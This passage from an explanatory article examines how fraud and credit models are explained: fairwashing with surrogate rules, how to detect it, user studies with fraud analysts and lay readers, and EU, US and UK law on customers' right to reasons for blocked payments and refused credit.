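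*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that a rule list tailored to the people who complained mostly works for everyone else too. The study used four datasets and tested logistic regressions as well as rules and trees as explanations. The logistic regressions could be less than half as unfair as the model and still match at least 81 percent of its decisions on re-arrest records and at least 90 percent on the other datasets. They did about as well on people they had not been fitted to. Many also worked for other models. On the census data, one matched 95 percent of a neural network's decisions and between 93 and 95 percent of the decisions of three models of other kinds. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the same misleading explanation.

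This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a fraud team extracts rules several times and keeps the one that makes most sense to the reviewers. If everyone expects thieves to use new devices, the team will keep "new device and amount over 500" and discard a rule about the customer's postcode, whichever features the model uses. The team has then favoured by hand the features that readers approve of, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's program did for the law students.

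### Detecting the choice

Comparing the fairness of the rules and the model isn't enough to prove manipulation, because an honest surrogate can also look fairer than the model. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues prove this in *Washing The Unwashable* (2022). Suppose a model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women. An honest rule list approves 90 percent of the people the model approves and 5 percent of those it refuses, with the same rates for both sexes. The list approves 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 56 percent of men and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 39 percent of women. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 17 without anyone intending it.

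To remove the other 17 points, a company has to make the rules err differently for each sex, for example by having them refuse more of the men whom the model approved and approve more of the women whom it refused. Shamsabadi and colleagues' test, FRAUD-Detect, checks for this by comparing the surrogate's errors in the two groups. The difference was much larger for manipulated surrogates than for honest ones, and companies that knew about the test and tried to evade it could not get the difference below 10 percentage points. However, the auditor needs to know each person's group and have the whole surrogate. A bank that shows each customer one short rule may not have given anyone enough information to run the test.

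A company can also manipulate the data it gives auditors. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) tests ways of selecting or altering an audit sample so that a model looks fairer. Statistical tests easily caught the methods that altered individuals' characteristics, but missed some other methods on three datasets, including BAF, the synthetic bank account applications. Larger samples made manipulation easier to detect. On another dataset, some manipulation went undetected when the sample was 10 percent of the original data, but not when it was 20 percent. On several datasets, a company generally could not reach the target level of fairness without being caught.

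A discouraging recent result concerns counterfactuals, which state what change in the data would have changed the decision. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ask whether an auditor can tell that a company passed over a better counterfactual. In one example, a lender can choose from five counterfactuals to give a rejected woman. The one with the fewest changes would have her earn slightly more and be a man. If the lender says it prefers the smallest overall change instead, the first choice would have her earn slightly more, be a year older and hold a permanent job. Both criteria are standard, and the lender can choose between them after seeing which counterfactual each one ranks first.

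Hinns and colleagues found in their experiments that ordinary variation between explanations was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking, so even an auditor with full access to the procedure could have trouble telling the two apart. They did not test rules, but a company choosing between rules has the same freedom, since it can say that it prefers the shortest, the most precise or the broadest. The researchers recommend fixing and standardising the procedure so that others can reproduce it, rather than relying on detecting cherry-picking afterwards. A bank, for example, could record the selection criterion, the data and the random seed before it extracts any rules.

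An auditor who suspects that a model uses a hidden feature can test this more directly by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) proves that one such pair is enough to expose the feature if the two cases get different decisions. For example, if two payments are identical except that the customer typed the card number in one of them, and the model blocks only that one, then its decisions depend on whether the number was typed, even if the displayed rule doesn't mention it. Getting the same decision for both payments doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, because it might matter for other payments.

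Such pairs rarely turn up in records, so an auditor would usually have to create them, and a dishonest company can prepare for that. Hinns and colleagues describe earlier work on models that are biased on real data but produce innocent-looking explanations, because the artificial cases that explanation methods generate don't resemble real ones. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes a measure, AXE, that uses only real cases. It tests how well the features listed as important in an explanation predict the model's output for similar cases. But AXE can't distinguish between two features that always agree in the data. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, x₁ predicts the model's output perfectly, so the wrong explanation would get the highest score. For payments, the auditor could avoid both problems by making two real purchases with the same phone, at the same shop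 and for the same amount, using a stored card for one and typing in the card number for the other.

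## What fraud reviewers do with explanations

A fraud analyst has about a minute per payment and has to rely on the reason shown on the screen, whereas an auditor can test the model with purchases of his own. An explanation might help the analyst predict what the model will do, for example with the next payment from a new device. It might help him catch the model's errors, for example by showing that a high score depends on a mistyped amount. Or it might help him release honest payments and stop fraudulent ones. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks may not help with the others. An analyst who knows that the model blocks every payment from a new device can predict those blocks without knowing whether a particular payment is fraudulent.

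### A test with half the payments fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts real payments from the large online retailer whose system scores payments from 0 to 1000. The researchers took all the payments from the review band and picked them so that half were frauds. The analysts accepted or declined each one. They worked first with only the payment details and the customer's history, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well.

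Each explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The lists came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method made for collections of decision trees. The analysts reviewed 200 payments at each of the first two stages and 300 with each kind of explanation.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per payment |
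|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

Once the analysts saw the score, their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 percent, hardly better than accepting every payment, which would have been right half the time. Jesus and colleagues suspect this is because the model is least certain about payments in the review band. The drop is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level that the study used (p = 0.08).

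Explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, but their advantage over the score alone was not statistically significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant. The methods also gave different reasons for the same payment. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared fewer than a quarter of their six features. One feature appeared in 90 percent of LIME's lists, and the analysts rated LIME the least helpful for deciding quickly.

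### Counting wrong decisions in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the same three analysts back for a second experiment and changed the set-up to match their real work. Frauds made up the usual 15 percent of the payments, and the analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 payments with each of seven displays.

Two of the displays were placebos. One listed six features drawn at random from the model's full set. The other listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the last two digits of the internet address or whether the amount contained a 4. If analysts did as well with these as with real explanations, the content of the real explanations could not have helped them.

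The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure, since approving everything would have been more accurate than the analysts were with any display. Accuracy also treats a 5 dollar mistake like a 5,000 dollar one. The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose. From the retailer's records and the analysts' own estimates, the researchers put these values on a payment of 100 dollars:

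- An honest payment that goes through is worth 400 dollars, 100 now and 300 in later purchases.
- Rejecting an honest payment costs 80 dollars on average. The retailer has a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the later 300 dollars.
- Approving a fraud costs 300 dollars. This covers the goods, the card processor's charges, and the risk of penalties and of attracting more thieves.

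This gives

regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

Rejecting the camera buyer's payment of 620 costs 496 if it is honest, and approving it costs 1,860 if it is a fraud. At these costs, rejecting a payment is cheaper when the chance of fraud exceeds about 21 percent. Among 100 payments of equal size with 15 frauds, approving everything would lose 13 percent of the possible revenue and rejecting everything would lose 20 percent.

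An escalated payment counts as correctly decided but adds ten minutes to the time.

### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

The last column of the table shows how often the analysts gave their confidence the top rating of 5.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per payment | Frauds caught | Escalated | Sure of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 48.6% | 5.9% | 12% |
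| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 49.3% | 2.2% | 24% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 38.4% | 3.2% | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 40.5% | 2.8% | 33% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 38.7% | 2.6% | 36% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 38.7% | 1.2% | – |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 29.9% | 1.6% | – |

The score cut the average time per payment from 79 to 51 seconds. Most of that probably came from escalations falling from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of payments. If each escalation adds ten minutes, this drop saves about 22 seconds per payment on average. The analysts also rejected fewer legitimate payments with the score (12 percent instead of 19), which raised their accuracy. But regret barely changed, because rejecting a legitimate payment costs much less than approving a fraudulent one.

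None of the real explanations significantly improved regret, accuracy or any other measure of correct decisions. Analysts took 16 seconds longer with SHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. They caught a smaller share of frauds with all three methods, but each display had only about 75 frauds, so the difference is about eight payments and may be due to chance.

The placebos did about as well as the real explanations on regret. But the analysts caught only 30 percent of frauds when shown the irrelevant facts, compared with 49 percent when shown the score alone. These displays came at the end of the experiment, so the analysts may have caught fewer because they were tired.

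Real explanations did change how the analysts felt. They were sure of 24 percent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 percent with LIME, the display with the highest regret. They rated the information as high quality 54 percent of the time with the score alone and 68 percent with LIME. They rated it lower with the placebos than with the data alone, although the placebo displays included the same data. So the analysts could tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but this did not improve their decisions.

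They also escalated about as many payments with the explanations as without them, so their confidence didn't show in their behaviour either. The law students who trusted a biased bail model after reading rules that left out race similarly overrated the explanation they were given. A bank that chooses its displays by asking analysts which they like could easily pick one that only slows them down.

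In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described using the explanations differently. One used them as pointers to parts of the data, but read them closely only if they kept agreeing with experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read and checked every explanation. Such checking may be why the explanations slowed the reviews, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that some of it would not happen in daily work. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily compare with the rest of the file, and a record of how accurate such reasons had been in earlier cases.

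### Why the two studies disagree

In the first study, the analysts were most accurate with data only and least accurate with the score. In the second, the score made analysts faster and no less accurate. Part of the difference arises because accuracy depends on the share of payments that are fraudulent. If only 15 percent of the payments in the first study had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest payments, their accuracy would have been highest with explanations, at about 78 to 80 percent, compared with about 77 percent with data only and 72 percent with the score.

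The score would still have come last, so the mix of cases can't fully explain the result. The analysts' expectations may also have mattered, since they knew from their work that most payments in the review band are legitimate. In the first study they accepted 77 percent of payments, although half were fraudulent. Chance is another possibility, because an accuracy measured on 200 payments has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The second study had 500 payments per display but could still have missed moderate effects. Its finding that explanations did not reduce regret held for every set of money values the researchers tried.

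In both studies, the analysts always started with data only, then got the score, then the explanations, so practice and fatigue could look like effects of the display. In the second study, SHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw and also the slowest. They may have learned to ignore explanations as they went on. Unlike at work, they got no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, and they might have learned to use the explanations better with it.

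Three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general, although they were the only analysts available for this work. The comparison is still sounder than in some better-known research. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in oxygen better with a model and its explanations than without either. No anaesthetist saw the model's prediction alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

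### A list of features is not a rule

Both fraud experiments tested lists of six features, not rules. For the camera buyer, such a list might show "device first seen six days ago" and "amount 620" in red and "three earlier orders" in green. It has no threshold and covers only that payment. The rule "new device and amount over 500" covers every payment that meets it, so an analyst can apply it to the next file or find a case that contradicts it. But a rule leaves out anything in the customer's favour, such as the earlier orders.

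Analysts would probably need less extra time to read two conditions than six features. These experiments can't show whether a rule would lead to better decisions. They also didn't measure how well analysts caught the model's errors. In the review band, the model passes the payment to an analyst without making a decision, and neither study counted how often analysts resisted a misleading score.

### Rules as a way to predict the model

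Among studies that tested rules, Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with 26 students had the most encouraging results. But after seeing a single anchor, the students only replaced their wrong guesses about the income model with "I don't know". They predicted its output correctly in about 44 percent of all cases before they saw an explanation and in 43 percent afterwards.

After one LIME explanation, students correctly predicted about 61 percent of all cases, but they also made many wrong guesses. On the re-arrest data, they became less accurate after a second LIME explanation, with 73 percent of their guesses right, compared with 96 percent after two anchors. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction with one anchor and 28 seconds with one LIME explanation.

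Most students (21 of 26) preferred anchors. Two expected to be more precise with LIME, and both were in fact more precise with anchors.

Answering "I don't know" creates more work for a fraud analyst than it did for the students, because he then has to study the file without the rule's help or escalate the payment, which takes ten minutes of a colleague's time. Amarasinghe and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Buçinca and others in which explanations that helped people predict a model's output did not reliably help them make a real decision.

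van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, found that rules don't always help even with prediction. Their system advised people with diabetes on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. The 45 participants did not have diabetes and imagined themselves as patients. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, hours slept and temperature. One group saw a rule with the advice, which named the deciding factor and the value at which the advice would change. Another group saw two similar past situations, and a third got no explanation.

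After 18 practice situations, the participants saw 30 new ones without advice or explanations. They had to predict what the system would advise and name the factor that decided it. Those who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the factor but not significantly better at predicting the advice.

They also felt they understood the system better than the group without explanations did. But across all participants, this feeling was practically uncorrelated (−0.007) with how well they predicted the system's advice. A fraud analyst might likewise learn that the device matters without learning how the model will treat the next new device.

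### When the advice is wrong

van der Waa and colleagues ran a second experiment with 45 other people to see what they would do with a system that made mistakes. Its advice was right two thirds of the time. It went wrong because it used the wrong thresholds for some factors. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system advised one only above 31. During practice, the participants learned after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover where the system failed. In the 30 test situations, they saw the advice and the explanation and chose a dose themselves.

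Participants did not make significantly more correct decisions with rules than without any explanation, even though the rules showed the system's faulty thresholds and should have made its mistakes easier to spot. They followed the system's advice more often with rules, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.049) and depends on leaving out one person in the rule group who followed the advice only a third of the time. The increase was much clearer for explanations that used past situations.

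For example, an analyst reviewing a blocked payment might read "new device and amount over 500", check the file and find that the device is new and the amount is 620. This confirms only that the model had correct data, though it can feel like confirmation that the block was right. Many honest customers buy expensive things with new phones, so the analyst has to look at something the rule doesn't mention to find out whether this customer is one of them.

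The participants were not professionals, and each group had only about 15 people. A trained analyst might be more sceptical, but analysts see hundreds of payments and often learn only weeks later, or never, whether they were right. The participants got immediate feedback during practice and still did no better with rules.

### What makes a rule hard to use

Companies keep rules short so that people can use them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how much length matters. The researchers wrote rule sets about the food and medicine that imaginary aliens needed, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, check one, or judge whether a changed fact would alter the answer. The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice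 questions.

They varied the number of lines from two to ten. Each extra line added only about one second to the time readers took to answer correctly, and each extra item in a rule's outcome added about two seconds. A new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out first, added about six seconds. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because readers were told to put accuracy before speed.

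People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a rule used a name for a combination of conditions, defined on a separate line, than when it spelled out the conditions each time. This matters for fraud rules because many of their conditions are short names for something complicated. An analyst who reads "unfamiliar circumstances" has to remember or look up which conditions it covers, and even "new device" has a definition.

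The type of question mattered more than the length of the rules. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to make a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were lower by about three quarters or more. An analyst faces this harder kind of question when a customer calls to say that the device isn't new and he has to work out whether the block would still stand. The experiment suggests that he will often get it wrong even with the whole rule set in front of him. If only one rule is displayed, he usually can't work it out at all.

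These results concern how well people can apply a rule, which is close to predicting the model. Participants did not have to judge whether the rules were good. Lage and colleagues describe earlier work on medical decision support in which very detailed explanations made people trust the system more and rely on it too much, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. So a short rule might keep an analyst more alert partly because it is less convincing.

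### Which rules people find plausible

Shorter rules aren't necessarily more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed people pairs of rules, usually a short one and a longer one that covered a similar number of cases, and asked which was more plausible. They collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs. The rules predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, how good life was in a city, how many traffic accidents a country had, and whether a film got good ratings.

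The researchers found that the correlation between a rule's length and its plausibility, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for traffic and films. A positive correlation means that people preferred longer rules. They did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four areas, perhaps because a single condition looks like too little evidence. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules because they were too short. Fraud analysts may also find two conditions too few when a case file contains dozens of facts.

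Some of the preference for longer rules came from misreading the word "and". In everyday language, "he invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. The researchers repeated the test with people who had first passed questions checking that they read "and" as "both at once". The preference disappeared for cities and shrank to 0.28 for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11 to 31 percent for cities and from 13 to 44 percent for mushrooms, even though the rules used "simultaneously".

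A reader could make the same mistake with "new device and amount over 500" by reading it as two separate grounds for a block. He would then expect the model to block every payment over 500, which would make him worse at predicting its decisions. "Blocked because both of these were true" would be clearer, though the quiz results suggest it wouldn't help everyone.

In a further test of the film rules, people also saw how many films met a rule's conditions and what percentage of those the rule got right. A higher percentage made a rule more plausible to them, but the number of films made no difference. In one pair, the first rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52 percent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 percent). The second percentage is much less certain because it comes from so few films.

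This result suggests that a bank could mislead its reviewers by printing a success rate next to each rule, as the analysts in the second fraud experiment more or less asked for. "95 percent of such payments were fraudulent" could refer to 19 payments out of 20 or 1,900 out of 2,000, and many reviewers would probably trust both equally. However, the participants in this study weren't experts in the subjects, and finding a rule plausible is different from being able to predict the model, catch its errors or decide a case well.

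## What a blocked customer is told and can do with it

A reviewer who doubts a displayed rule can look at the rest of the file, but a blocked customer has only what the company tells her. The leading EU ruling on what it must tell her is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in 2025. The case was about credit, but the right to this information also covers other serious decisions that a company makes entirely by machine.

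A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman known in the case as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to pay it. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

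The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used, so that they can give their side and contest the decision. A company must explain even a complex system, but a formula or an account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

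An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to get much more, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU did not require this. It suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the ruling a pyrrhic victory because people don't get detailed technical information and face a burdensome procedure over trade secrets.

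### The camera buyer's message under this test

The CJEU's test can be applied to the short rule "new device and amount over 500", although the court did not discuss short rules. The result depends on how the rule relates to the model.

If the bank decides by rules alone and this rule triggered the block, the message nearly passes. It describes what the bank did and names both items of data, but it omits the date when the bank thinks it first saw the camera buyer's phone, which she needs to spot a mistake. If the condition on the amount is redundant, the message still correctly names the data the bank used, but it misleads her about what a smaller payment would have changed. The CJEU thought this kind of information, about the effect of different data, might be worth telling CK.

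If the rule also depends on a risk score, the message is inadequate. The bank may have used hundreds of items of data to calculate the score, and the customer learns about only two. Adding "and our system rated the payment as high risk" would describe the procedure better, but she still wouldn't know which data the rating was based on.

A surrogate rule does worst because the CJEU requires an explanation of what the company "actually applied". A surrogate that cites the customer's device fails this requirement if the model never used the device, even if the surrogate has high fidelity. CK's case was similar in one respect. The agency described an equal weighting that gave CK a good score, but its actual profiling led to a refusal. The CJEU held that the agency had to explain how it reached the refusal.

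A bank can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed data, but it may not have done so for the changes a customer will infer from a surrogate rule. This is a reason to treat the two differently, even though a bank could object that neither reveals the procedure and that the CJEU was willing to accept a counterfactual.

### Why many fraud blocks fall outside these rights

The GDPR right to an explanation applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Freezing the account that receives a customer's salary would probably also qualify, but blocking a single payment for a camera probably wouldn't, because she can pay for it some other way.

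A decision can fall under the GDPR right even if a human reviews it. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a credit score from an outside agency counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). By the same reasoning, a fraud score might count as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it.

The EU's newer AI Act drops the word "solely". Its Article 86 entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The credit entry on that list includes systems that assess creditworthiness but excludes those "used for the purpose of detecting financial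 fraud".

The exclusion hardly matters for card payments, because a system that looks for stolen cards doesn't assess creditworthiness. It matters more for loans. If a lender refuses one applicant because of a low credit score and another because a fraud model flagged the application, only the first refusal comes under the credit entry. The list has no such exclusion for life and health insurance. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, which discusses draft guidelines from the European Commission, an insurer's risk system remains high-risk even if it also helps to detect fraud, unless the fraud part is really a separate system.

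The start date is also unclear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed the main obligations for the listed systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to apply already. But the postponed sections include the provision that makes a listed system "high-risk", so a company could argue that Article 86 has no systems to apply to until December 2027.

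Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. Górski therefore treats the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, as the central text for loans. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, the directive entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of that processing. A person who only wants to pay for a camera is not asking for credit, so the directive usually won't help her.

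An older law, the EU's Payment Services Directive of 2015, may help her more. It requires a bank that refuses a payment order to notify the customer and, if possible, give the reasons and explain how to correct any factual mistake that led to the refusal. If the bank blocks the card itself, it must also give reasons, unless that would compromise security. Both duties apply whether or not the decision was automated and however serious its effects are. But they apply to payment providers, not to shops that reject orders, and the directive doesn't specify how detailed the reasons must be, so "suspected fraud" may be enough.

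### Refused credit in the United States

US law gives people no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A surrogate rule that names a feature the model didn't use would not meet this requirement, however well it matched the model's decisions.

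In another respect, the American standard requires less than the displayed rule provides. Under the commentary, a lender may name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, for example by writing "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads only "length of residence" may not know whether the period was too short or too long.

In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told lenders that the complexity of their models didn't excuse vague reasons. It withdrew the circulars on 12 May 2025, but the statutory duty remains, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The same work reports that, from 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require explanations of consequential decisions.

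The camera buyer would usually get no such notice, even if she tried to pay by credit card. Regulation B generally does not count a refusal to authorise a purchase at the point of sale as an adverse action, the kind of decision a creditor must give reasons for.

### Closed and frozen accounts

When a bank closes an account, the customer loses far more than one purchase, but she may learn even less about the reason. American banks' contracts generally let them close accounts without explanation. If a bank has reported a transaction to the authorities as suspicious, federal law also forbids it to tell the customer about the report. British law makes it a crime for bank staff to reveal such a report if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. These laws cover the report and the investigation, not every fraud alert, but a bank that is unsure what it may disclose has a good reason to stay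 silent.

New British rules, the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Terminations) (Amendment) Regulations 2025, generally require providers to give customers 90 days' notice and a sufficiently detailed and specific reason before closing their accounts. The regulations cover contracts made from 28 April 2026, with an exception for suspected serious crime. That exception may exclude customers wrongly suspected of fraud, who would benefit most from a reason. The regulations also apply only to closures, not to a blocked payment or an account frozen for a week.

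A lawsuit can sometimes make a bank disclose more. In *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank* (2018), a barrister sued after NatWest froze his accounts and would not explain why. The English High Court refused to dismiss his claim that the bank had not genuinely suspected him, and it allowed him to inspect the bank's suspicion reports. The case was not about a model's reasons, and few customers could afford to sue.

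In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. It argued that its employees had made the decisions to close accounts, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how the decisions were made. The dispute with Ola partly concerned a score for the probability that a driver would commit fraud.

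The drivers won a right to information, but not necessarily to the reasons in their own cases. According to Górski, the Amsterdam court held in one of the rulings that a company only has to disclose the general weights of the factors. A driver could learn that cancelled trips count heavily across all drivers and still not know whether they affected the decision about him. This holding looks hard to reconcile with the later CJEU ruling, which requires the explanation to relate to the result the person received.

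### A rule compared with a counterfactual

The camera buyer might want to correct wrong data, contest the block or avoid another one. Suppose the bank can send her either the rule or a counterfactual: "From your old phone, this payment would have gone through."

| Her aim | The rule | The counterfactual | What would help more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct wrong data | Names two items to check | Names one | All the data used, with dates |
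| Contest the block | Gives two grounds to dispute, if they are the real ones | Helps mainly if it exposes a forbidden feature | Evidence that she made the payment |
| Avoid another block | May wrongly suggest that either change is enough | Gives one change that works if all else stays the same | A way to confirm the payment |

Either message helps a customer correct wrong data only by luck. If the bank has the wrong delivery address on file and the model relied on it, neither message mentions the mistake. The CJEU pointed out that the GDPR gives people a separate right to access their personal data so that they can check it, and a short reason does not replace that right.

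A counterfactual is more useful than a blocking rule to a customer who wants to avoid another block, because only the counterfactual shows what would have gone through. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also thinks counterfactuals may suit the CJEU's approach to credit scoring.

But a counterfactual changes only the features it names and holds everything else fixed, which customers can't do. When the camera buyer used the old phone, for example, she also had to type in her card number. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who takes two years to follow the advice. She assumes it still holds now that she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not.

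Customers need different counterfactuals depending on whether they want to contest a decision or get a better result next time. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a customer who wants a better result needs to hear about features she can change, such as her income. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know what would have happened if she had been a man or white, and people can't easily change those features. One message is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

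Testing forbidden features one at a time also isn't enough. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still have rejected a woman if she had been white or if she had been a man, but would have interviewed her if she had been both. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 counterfactuals. A company that chooses which one to send can easily leave out the one that would reveal the discrimination.

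Huang and Grote suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The camera buyer could then ask about her old phone, a payment of 490, or both. She could find a redundant condition in two tries, but a thief could ask the same questions.

### What people without technical training make of explanations

Warren, Keane and Byrne compared causal and counterfactual explanations in *Features of Explainability* (2022). A causal explanation gives the cause of a decision, which is roughly what a displayed rule offers. The 127 participants predicted a simple system's decisions after receiving causal explanations, counterfactual explanations, or none. Counterfactual explanations improved predictions compared with no explanation, but not compared with causal explanations. Participants still found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more.

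In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked people how fair automated decisions seemed in situations such as a loan application. The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who could compare several styles. Among those who saw only one, differences between the situations obscured any effect of the explanation. A blocked customer normally sees one explanation, so rewording it may do little to make the decision seem fairer to her.

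Participants in both experiments judged invented cases or other people's. Someone who can't pay her rent may read an explanation more carefully, or more angrily. Neither experiment measured whether people managed to get wrong decisions against them reversed, which is the result that matters most here.

Lawyers have doubts about the explanations too. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal scholars several technical explanations of automated decisions and could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law and found that the methods fell short, particularly in how correctly they describe the model. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a more recent systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that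 studies meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fail to do so.

Górski goes further and calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply on paper while the customer learns nothing she can use. He argues that lenders should instead justify their decisions roughly as a court does, with the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. The camera buyer might then get a letter that gives the date the bank first saw her phone, the contract term that allows the block, and how to lift it.

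She would certainly find such a letter more useful than a rule with two conditions. But Górski deliberately separates how a decision was reached from how the company justifies it afterwards, and a surrogate rule is flawed because it too can differ from how the decision was reached. If the model had not used the new phone in its decision, a well-argued letter about the phone would mislead her more than the short rule would. Górski suggests that language models could write these justifications, supported by rules that experts have written. The letters would then be easy to produce and convincing, so somebody would still have to check them against the model. His evidence about readers is also limited, since it comes largely from lawyers who found technical explanations alien, not from people refused credit.

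### Evidence that a block was wrong

Even a faithful and readable explanation may not help someone prove that the decision was a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show why by separating two kinds of error. A block can be wrong about the person, because she is honest. It can also be wrong by the bank's own policy, which is

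block if p(x) > τ

where x is the customer's true data, p(x) is the real probability of fraud given those data, and τ is the risk above which the bank chooses to block. In practice, the bank uses an estimate of p and whatever data it has on file, and either can be wrong.

Suppose the bank sets τ at 21 percent, roughly the online retailer's break-even point. If 30 percent of payments like the camera buyer's are frauds, blocking hers is correct under this policy, even though she is honest, as are seven in ten customers like her. The model made no error, so an explanation of it can't reveal one.

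Counterfactuals can reveal inconsistent decisions. Suppose the bank blocks a customer's payment of 501 but would have allowed 499. If the two payments are so similar that they deserve the same decision, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the customer's case. Most models make such errors, so the conflict gives the bank no reason to lift her block.

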